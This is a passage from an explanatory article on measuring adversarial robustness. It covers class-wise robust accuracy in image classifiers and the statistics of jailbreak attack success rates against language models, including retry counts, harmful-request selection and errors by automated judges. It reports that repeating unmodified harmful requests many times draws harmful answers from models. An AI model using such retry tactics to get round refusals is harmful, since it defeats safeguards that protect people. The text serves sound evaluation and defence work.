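Zhi and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar the classes look. Under attack, their networks often confuse cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another, while vehicles are easier to tell from animals. Under a PGD attack, one of their networks classified 71.9% of ships correctly but only 21.2% of cats.

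Cats are a weak class in many other networks too. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared 22 RobustBench models class by class, 17 trained on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four. Because the models came from many different training methods, Shah and colleagues attributed the pattern to the images rather than the training.

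They scored each image without running attacks. The score is proportional to the gap between the classifier's probability for the true class and its highest probability for any other class, or zero if the classifier is wrong. It is a lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the label. The score for a class is the mean over its images, and the overall score is again the mean of the class scores weighted by class size.

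They also report that more robust models tend to have more disparity between classes. This is true of the measure they plot, the highest class score minus the lowest. But that difference can't be large when all of a model's scores are close to zero, and the ratio of the highest score to the lowest can rank models the other way. One CIFAR-10 model has an overall score of 0.105 and class scores from 0.047 to 0.158, a difference of 0.111 and a ratio of more than three. Another has an overall score of 0.526 and class scores from 0.335 to 0.654, a larger difference of 0.319 but a ratio of about two.

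A relative measure mostly gives the opposite result. Shah and colleagues also calculate a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for income inequality, which divides the differences between classes by the mean. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest overall scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients. They also have the five highest worst-class scores, so someone who cared only about the weakest class would still choose one of them, despite the wider gap.

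A small difference between classes can mean that a model fails on all of them, and a classifier that is always wrong under attack has no difference at all. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the error rate for each ImageNet class under a 40-step PGD attack. An ordinary network had a mean error of 94.06%, with a standard deviation across classes of 4.71 points. After adversarial training, the mean error was 70.32% and the standard deviation 15.77 points, so the less robust network had the more even error rates.

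### Which class attracts the errors

Per-class robust accuracy shows which classes' inputs the classifier gets wrong under attack, but not which labels it gives them, which matters to an attacker who wants a particular label. Medi and colleagues measure this with the Class False Positive Score, the share of all misclassified inputs that the classifier assigns to a given class. With ten classes, an even spread would give each class a score of 10%.

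"Deer" is the class most often misclassified under attack, so an attacker who wants any wrong label would do best to start with a photograph of a deer. The most common wrong answer is "cat", which makes it a fairly easy target for an attacker who wants that particular label, whatever the photograph shows.

The pattern also appears without an attack. On unaltered images, "airplane" and "cat" scored highest across several kinds of network, while "bird", "deer" and "dog" scored low even though the networks did worst on those three classes. "Cat" also scored highest on images with ordinary damage such as blur or noise. Medi and colleagues suggest that cat photographs vary so much that the region a network assigns to "cat" borders the regions of nearly all other classes, but they didn't test this explanation.

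"Cat" had the lowest robust accuracy in Zhi and colleagues' network and the lowest certified score in most of Shah and colleagues' models, so classifiers may mislabel many cat images and also mistake images from other classes for cats.

The Class False Positive Score divides by the number of errors, so it does not measure how many errors a network makes. If 5 of one network's 10 errors are labelled "cat", and 2,500 of another's 5,000, both score 50% for "cat". The score is also not skew-invariant, which means that it changes with the mix of classes in the test set. Adding more dogs would probably raise the score for "cat" even if the network stayed the same. The success rate of a targeted attack towards each class is a more direct way to compare networks, provided that the tester leaves out images that already belong to the target class.

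### One image out of a hundred

Per-class figures are less certain than overall ones because they are based on fewer inputs. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a worst-class robust accuracy of 1% means the network got one image right. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. For two correct images, it runs from about 0.2% to 7.0%. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so a worst-class robust accuracy of 2% is no evidence of improvement over 1%.

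The CIFAR-10 figures are much more precise. With 1,000 images per class, the interval for the worst class is roughly 16% to 21% under standard adversarial training and 22% to 27% under TRADES. The gap between CODAT (32.3%) and WAT (30.9%) could be due to chance. In Sun and colleagues' malware data, a fifth of the files are for testing, including only about 20 from the smallest group, so each of those files changes that group's accuracy by about five percentage points.

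Zhi and colleagues combine worst-class and mean robust accuracy into a "fairness elasticity coefficient". The coefficient is e^(u − v), where u is the relative gain in worst-class accuracy over standard adversarial training and v is the relative loss in mean accuracy. Standard adversarial training scores 1. The formula ignores sampling error, so a gain of a single image can produce a high score. On CIFAR-10, CODAT raises worst-class accuracy from 18.8% to 32.3%, a gain of 135 images, and scores 2.03. On CIFAR-100, it raises worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, a gain of one image, and scores 2.81.

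Taking the minimum over classes biases the result downward, because each per-class figure is partly luck and the lowest tends to come from a class that was unlucky. Suppose all 100 classes of a test set had a true robust accuracy of 22%, with 100 images each. The worst class in the test would average only about 12%. For ten classes of 1,000 images with a true robust accuracy of 47%, the worst would average about 44.6%. The bias is much too small to explain the 18.8% on CIFAR-10, and even on CIFAR-100 luck alone would almost never produce a class at 1%, so those classes really are weak. The bias matters more when several classes are nearly tied for last place, or when a tester compares data sets with different numbers of classes.

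Studies of other worst-group measures have found the same effect. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image data sets, pairs K classes with K styles to form K² groups. Its analysis shows that expected worst-group accuracy falls as K grows, especially when each group has few examples. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found the effect with only four groups. It tests methods that give each input a set of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. In the worst group, the sets contained the right label only 85.6% to 88.4% of the time on average. The worst group also fell short of 90% in simulations of a method that was exactly valid for every group, so the shortfall isn't necessarily a fault in the methods.

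Measures of disparity have the opposite bias: they come out too high. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show this for six common measures, including the difference between the best and worst groups. For the variance between groups, they give the size of the bias:

expected measured variance = true variance + mean sampling variance of the groups.

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes it. Amerehi and Healy's results are a good test of this correction because ImageNet has only 50 test images per class. Sampling error accounts for about half of the variance between classes in the ordinary network and about 15% in the adversarially trained one. The corrected standard deviations are roughly 3.4 and 14.5 points, so accuracy still varies much more between classes in the adversarially trained network. Lum and colleagues also warn that recalculating such a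 measure on random resamples of the data, the usual way to get a confidence interval, adds further noise and can produce intervals that miss the true value far too often.

A tester can avoid the bias in the minimum by finding the weakest class on half of the images and measuring its robust accuracy on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate for that class, although another class may be weaker. With CIFAR-100, only 50 images of the class are left for the measurement, so the mean robust accuracy of the ten weakest classes, chosen and measured in the same way, would be steadier.

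A weak attack makes every class look more robust than it is, and the error can be larger for the worst class than for the mean. CFOL, a method that Zhi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, had a mean robust accuracy of 47.46% under PGD-100 and 43.01% under the stronger AutoAttack, a drop of 4.5 points. Its worst-class accuracy fell by 10.2 points, from 32.30% to 22.10%.

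## Comparing results from different attack sets

Two attack success rates are hard to compare if the testers ran different attacks, allowed different numbers of tries or judged success differently. The mix of attacks is enough to put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks against each of two systems, some weak and some strong:

| | Weak attacks that succeed | Strong attacks that succeed | Pooled ASR |
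|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 18 of 900 (2%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 6.8% |
| System Y | 2 of 200 (1%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 32.2% |

System Y does better than X against both types of attack, but its pooled ASR is almost five times as high. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because a pooled ASR, like a micro average, is a mean weighted by the number of attacks of each type, and X faced mostly weak attacks while Y faced mostly strong ones. Testers who fail with weak attacks have a reason to try strong ones, so a well-defended system may face a harder set.

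The TPR of an attack detector is a weighted mean of the same kind. If a detector catches 98% of weak attacks and 50% of strong ones at some threshold, its TPR is 93.2% on X's mix and 59.6% on Y's, with the same FPR. An ROC curve depends on the mix of attacks within the positives, though not on the ratio of positives to negatives. The AUC also depends on this mix, because it is the mean of the AUCs for each attack type, weighted by the number of attacks of that type.

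The simplest remedy is to report a rate for each type. A tester who needs a single number can apply the same weights to both systems. With equal weights, X has an ASR of 26% and Y 20.5%. Y has the lower ASR under any common weighting because its rate is lower on both types. If each system were better on one type, the order would depend on the weights, which should then reflect the attacks that the systems are likely to face. If the attacker knows which type works best, the relevant rate is the highest one, which is 50% for X and 40% for Y. (Robust accuracy goes further and takes the worst attack on each input.) However, X's 50% comes from only 100 attacks, so chance could just about explain the ten-point gap.

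Published benchmarks combine results from very different attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 264 harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. On average, 18.65% of the responses under attack broke the benchmark's safety rules, but the rate for individual attack categories ranged from 12.0% to 35.7%. A benchmark with more attacks from the most successful category would have produced a higher figure for the same models.

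The measured effect of attacks also depends on which models are tested. Without jailbreaks, 11.08% of responses broke the rules, so the attacks raised the rate by 7.57 percentage points. An earlier version of the benchmark had found a rise of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller rise as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. For the three smaller models in the new version, the mean rise was about 21 points, close to the old figure. If all eight models count equally, the mean rise for the five larger ones must have been about zero.

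### What a success rate for a language model estimates

A classifier's errors are easy to count because every test input has a correct label. A language model's free-text responses have no such label, so testers usually apply the attack to each of a list of harmful requests and have a judge decide whether the response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. ASR then usually means the share of requests for which the attack succeeded. If the attack gets several tries at each request, this can be much higher than the share of responses that were harmful.

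Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. If one attack scores 65% and another 40%, the first has the higher rate, but saying it is the better attack is a claim about requests and responses beyond those in the test. They say a comparison is meaningful if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity validly.

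They compare a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. A larger trial would make both figures more precise but still not comparable. They don't object to attack testing as such, and the problem doesn't arise for a tester who only wants examples of what can go wrong, because there are no rates to compare.

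### One try or 392

The analogy applies to a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival method against the same model. They collected 392 responses to each request for their own method and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge, but collected only one response per request for the rival method.

To see how much this matters, let p be the chance that a single try succeeds on a given request. If the tries are independent, the chance that all K of them fail is (1 − p)^K, so

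chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

For p = 1% and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | almost 100% |

If every request were equally easy, a 0.56% chance of success per try would produce the 89%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the average chance per try must have been higher, but we can't work out how much higher from the 89% alone.

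An attack's average chance of success per try doesn't determine its attack success rate (ASR) over many tries. Suppose an attack always works on 20 of 100 requests and never on the other 80. Its ASR is 20% with one try and 20% with 49. If each try instead has a 20% chance of working on any request, the ASR is 20% with one try and practically 100% with 49. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they repeated part of Huang and colleagues' experiment. The ASR for one response stayed around 20% under most of the model settings they tried, while the ASR for the best of 49 responses varied considerably.

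Both kinds of rate can be useful. The best result over many tries matters to an attacker who can retry freely, while the single-try rate is more relevant to a service that blocks users after one or two suspicious requests. Problems arise when a rate of one kind is compared with a rate of the other.

### Repeating the request as a baseline

If an attack gets many tries, a fair baseline should get the same number. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues and gave them, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They collected 50 responses to each request, and the judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for unmodified requests with one response each, and 88% for the best jailbreak method on this model. The judges were not identical and the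 sampling settings may have differed, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But most of the other methods scored below 60%, even though they also had about 50 tries.

An October follow-up, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), repeated 50 unmodified requests 100 times each on the same model. According to three automated judges, the ASR was 0% with one response per request, but 100%, 80% and 50% with 100 responses. One of the researchers informally read the responses and estimated about 42%. Repetition evidently does produce some harmful answers, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. The measured ASR also depends heavily on who or what judges the responses.

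Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing the number of responses allowed per request. Against Vicuna, another open model, the first method had an ASR of 32% with one response per request, and the second had 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five, the first had 66% and the second 16%. The change also left the second method with fewer starting points for its search, so the number of responses may not fully explain the reversal.

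### Predicting the rate for more tries

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal with nothing changed except the number of tries. One method had a lower ASR than another with one try per request and a higher one with 15. If request i has a chance pᵢ per try, then

ASR with N tries = mean over all requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N,

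so the order can change whenever two methods spread their chances differently over the requests.

Each pᵢ can be estimated as the share of 100 tries that succeeded, and the estimates put into the formula. This takes less compute than running thousands of tries per request, but it fails for the hardest requests. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per try has a 61% chance of no success in 100 tries. Its estimated pᵢ is then zero, which implies that it will never succeed, although it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

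Feng and colleagues instead assume that the pᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of tries, this leads to

1 − ASR with N tries ≈ (1 − ASR with n tries) × (n/N)^b,

where b comes from the pattern of successes in the first n tries and is smaller when more requests have chances close to zero. If the ASR is 60% after 100 tries and b is 0.3, the predicted ASR after 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. They tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Predictions for 1,000 tries from 100 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut.

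They also derive a confidence interval from the uncertainty in b. The interval ignores error in the measured ASR after n tries, so it is probably too narrow if the list of requests is short. The formula doesn't apply to attacks that learn from earlier failures, since their tries aren't independent. Any mistakes the judge makes in scoring successes also carry over into the extrapolated ASR.

### Requests that aren't harmful

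A model can have a high ASR because it answers requests it has no reason to refuse. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, between 31% and 52% of the unmodified requests succeeded on the first try, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% or more did. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous. For example, one "adult content" request was for tips on using dating apps.

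They compared each of the ten requests under "political activities" with the OpenAI usage policy that it was supposed to violate. Answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be fine for two. Many of the requests only ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine would have an ASR of 90% in this category. Chu and colleagues had reported over 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy.

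When each request was sent unmodified and answered once, Llama 2 7B's ASR was 31% on Chu and colleagues' list and 0% on Nguyen and colleagues' list. The choice of requests probably explains part of this difference.

Differences in difficulty also undermine comparisons between kinds of harm. If a model's ASR is higher for hate speech than for fraud, the hate speech requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Maple and colleagues screened their requests, keeping only those that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models. They favoured requests that most models handled safely, and two people made the final choice. This screening removes most pointless requests, but the remaining ones are no longer a random sample of each kind of harm.

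### The judge is a classifier too

A judge sorts responses into successes and failures for the attacker, so it has a TPR and an FPR of its own. Here the positive class is "the attack really succeeded". Let α be the true success rate. The judge flags a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the rest, which gives

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. Per 100 responses, the counts are:

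| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes flagged | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
| Failures flagged | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Correct judgements | 80 | 80 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system. Most of its mistakes on A are missed successes, which lower the measured ASR, while most on B are false alarms, which raise it. Readers therefore can't rule out a gap of this size from the judge's accuracy alone.

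Real judges behave differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another case, two judges ranked the same models in opposite order: a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave them 64% and 36%.

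Judges can also give different results because they use different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues compared a keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, with a language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is. Of eight attack methods, the one with the highest mean ASR under the keyword check (96.0%) had the lowest under the language model (2.7%). On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed only restated the request, which is not a refusal but is of no use to an attacker.

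### Which way the errors push

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when a judge's errors raise the measured rate and when they lower it. The two kinds of mistake cancel if

α = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR).

The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below this value and too low when it is above. The value is 0.30/0.40, or 75%, for system B and 0.16/0.40, or 40%, for system A. Both systems have a true rate of 50%, so the judge overstates the rate for B and understates it for A. For a very robust system, α is close to zero and nearly everything the judge flags is a mistake. If no attack succeeds, the measured ASR equals the FPR.

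Many tries make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of only 1% would produce an ASR of 39.5% after 50 tries per request, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The calculation is the same 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ as in the table of tries, except that the 1% is now the judge's FPR instead of the attack's success rate. Testing a judge on single responses is therefore not enough if an attack counts as successful when any of 50 responses is flagged.

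*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automated judges to be unreliable. People labelled 6,642 responses that one such judge had flagged as harmful, collected from attacks on four models. They labelled only 1,437 of them, or about 22%, as harmful. Four other judges then rated a balanced subset of the responses and did little better than chance. One judge's accuracy on unmodified requests, for example, was 45% for one model's responses and 58% for another's.

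These figures come from hard cases, because the study left out every response that the first judge had passed as safe, including most of the plain refusals, which any judge should recognise. Accuracy over all responses would surely be higher. But the selection matches what happens when an attacker generates thousands of responses and reports the ones that a judge flags. One attack that works this way had the highest ASR in the study's main example and the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

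Judges can also under-report harm, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found when it compared its judge with human labels on 200 responses, half of them flagged. The judge agreed with the labels on 93% of the responses.

### Correcting a measured rate

A tester who knows the judge's TPR and FPR can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50% for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50% for system B. Epidemiologists have used the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form and notes that it assumes the TPR is higher than the FPR. If the two are equal, the judge flags successes and failures at the same rate, so its output contains no information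 about α.

The correction becomes unstable well before that point, because it divides every error by TPR − FPR. If a tester estimates the FPR three percentage points too high, the corrected rate falls from 50% to 47.4% for system B, but from 50% to 28.6% for a judge with a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%.

Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. If m is the measured ASR over n responses, and people have labelled n₁ real successes and n₀ failures to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

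[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

For system B, take 1,000 responses and 100 labelled examples of each kind:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| Corrected | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Corrected, with 10,000 responses | 50% | 41% to 59% |

The uncorrected interval is narrow and misses the true rate. Collecting ten times as many responses barely narrows the corrected interval, because most of its width comes from the 200 human labels. With the weaker judge, 1,000 responses and the same number of labels would give 50% plus or minus 76 points, which covers every possible rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then adding more labels of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For a robust model, the added labels would mostly be for failed attacks.

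### Error rates that don't carry over

The correction also requires the TPR and FPR to be accurate for the responses being judged. Maple and colleagues tested their judge on 859 labelled responses and found that it missed 16.4% of the violations and flagged 37.9% of the safe responses. For their overall ASR of 18.65%, the formula gives (0.1865 − 0.379)/(0.836 − 0.379), or −42%.

A negative success rate is impossible, so these error rates can't apply to the judge in the benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would produce an ASR of about that size even if every response were safe. If the judge flagged violations at least as often as safe responses, its FPR in the benchmark was at most 18.65%. Its FPR may have been higher on the labelled responses because they included fewer plain refusals, or more of the strange outputs that some attacks produce. Maple and colleagues warn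 that their absolute rates are imprecise. They grade each model relative to a reference model, which removes only the part of the judge's error that is common to both.

Using a judge's error rates from one system to correct the results for another is just as risky. If a tester measured the judge's TPR and FPR on system A and used them for both systems, the corrected rate would be 50% for A and 73% for B, and the gap between two equally safe systems would grow from 14 points to 23. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of successes changes, provided that TPR and FPR stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when TPR and FPR change.

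In Fiedler's example, which involves no attacks, a language model judged the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
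| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates selects the wrong model with high confidence and leaves a larger error than making no correction. Using separate error rates avoids the false confidence, but the interval is too wide to be useful.

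PPI++ takes the mean of the human labels for each model's own responses. It then adjusts that mean by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all the responses and its rate on the labelled ones. The fraction shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is just the mean of the human labels. In the biology example, PPI++ put the correct model ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

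Labelling a system's own responses also allows a simpler calculation, which never divides by TPR − FPR. The tester has people check a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the unflagged ones. Then

α = measured ASR × share of flagged responses that are real successes + (1 − measured ASR) × share of unflagged responses that are real successes.

For system B, 45 of the 60 flagged responses are real successes (75%), and so are 5 of the 40 unflagged ones (12.5%), so α = 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 50%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects its rates with the first term only, which would give 45% here because it omits the successes the judge missed. The 75% and 12.5% shares depend on how often attacks succeed as well as on the judge, so each new system or attack needs its own labels.
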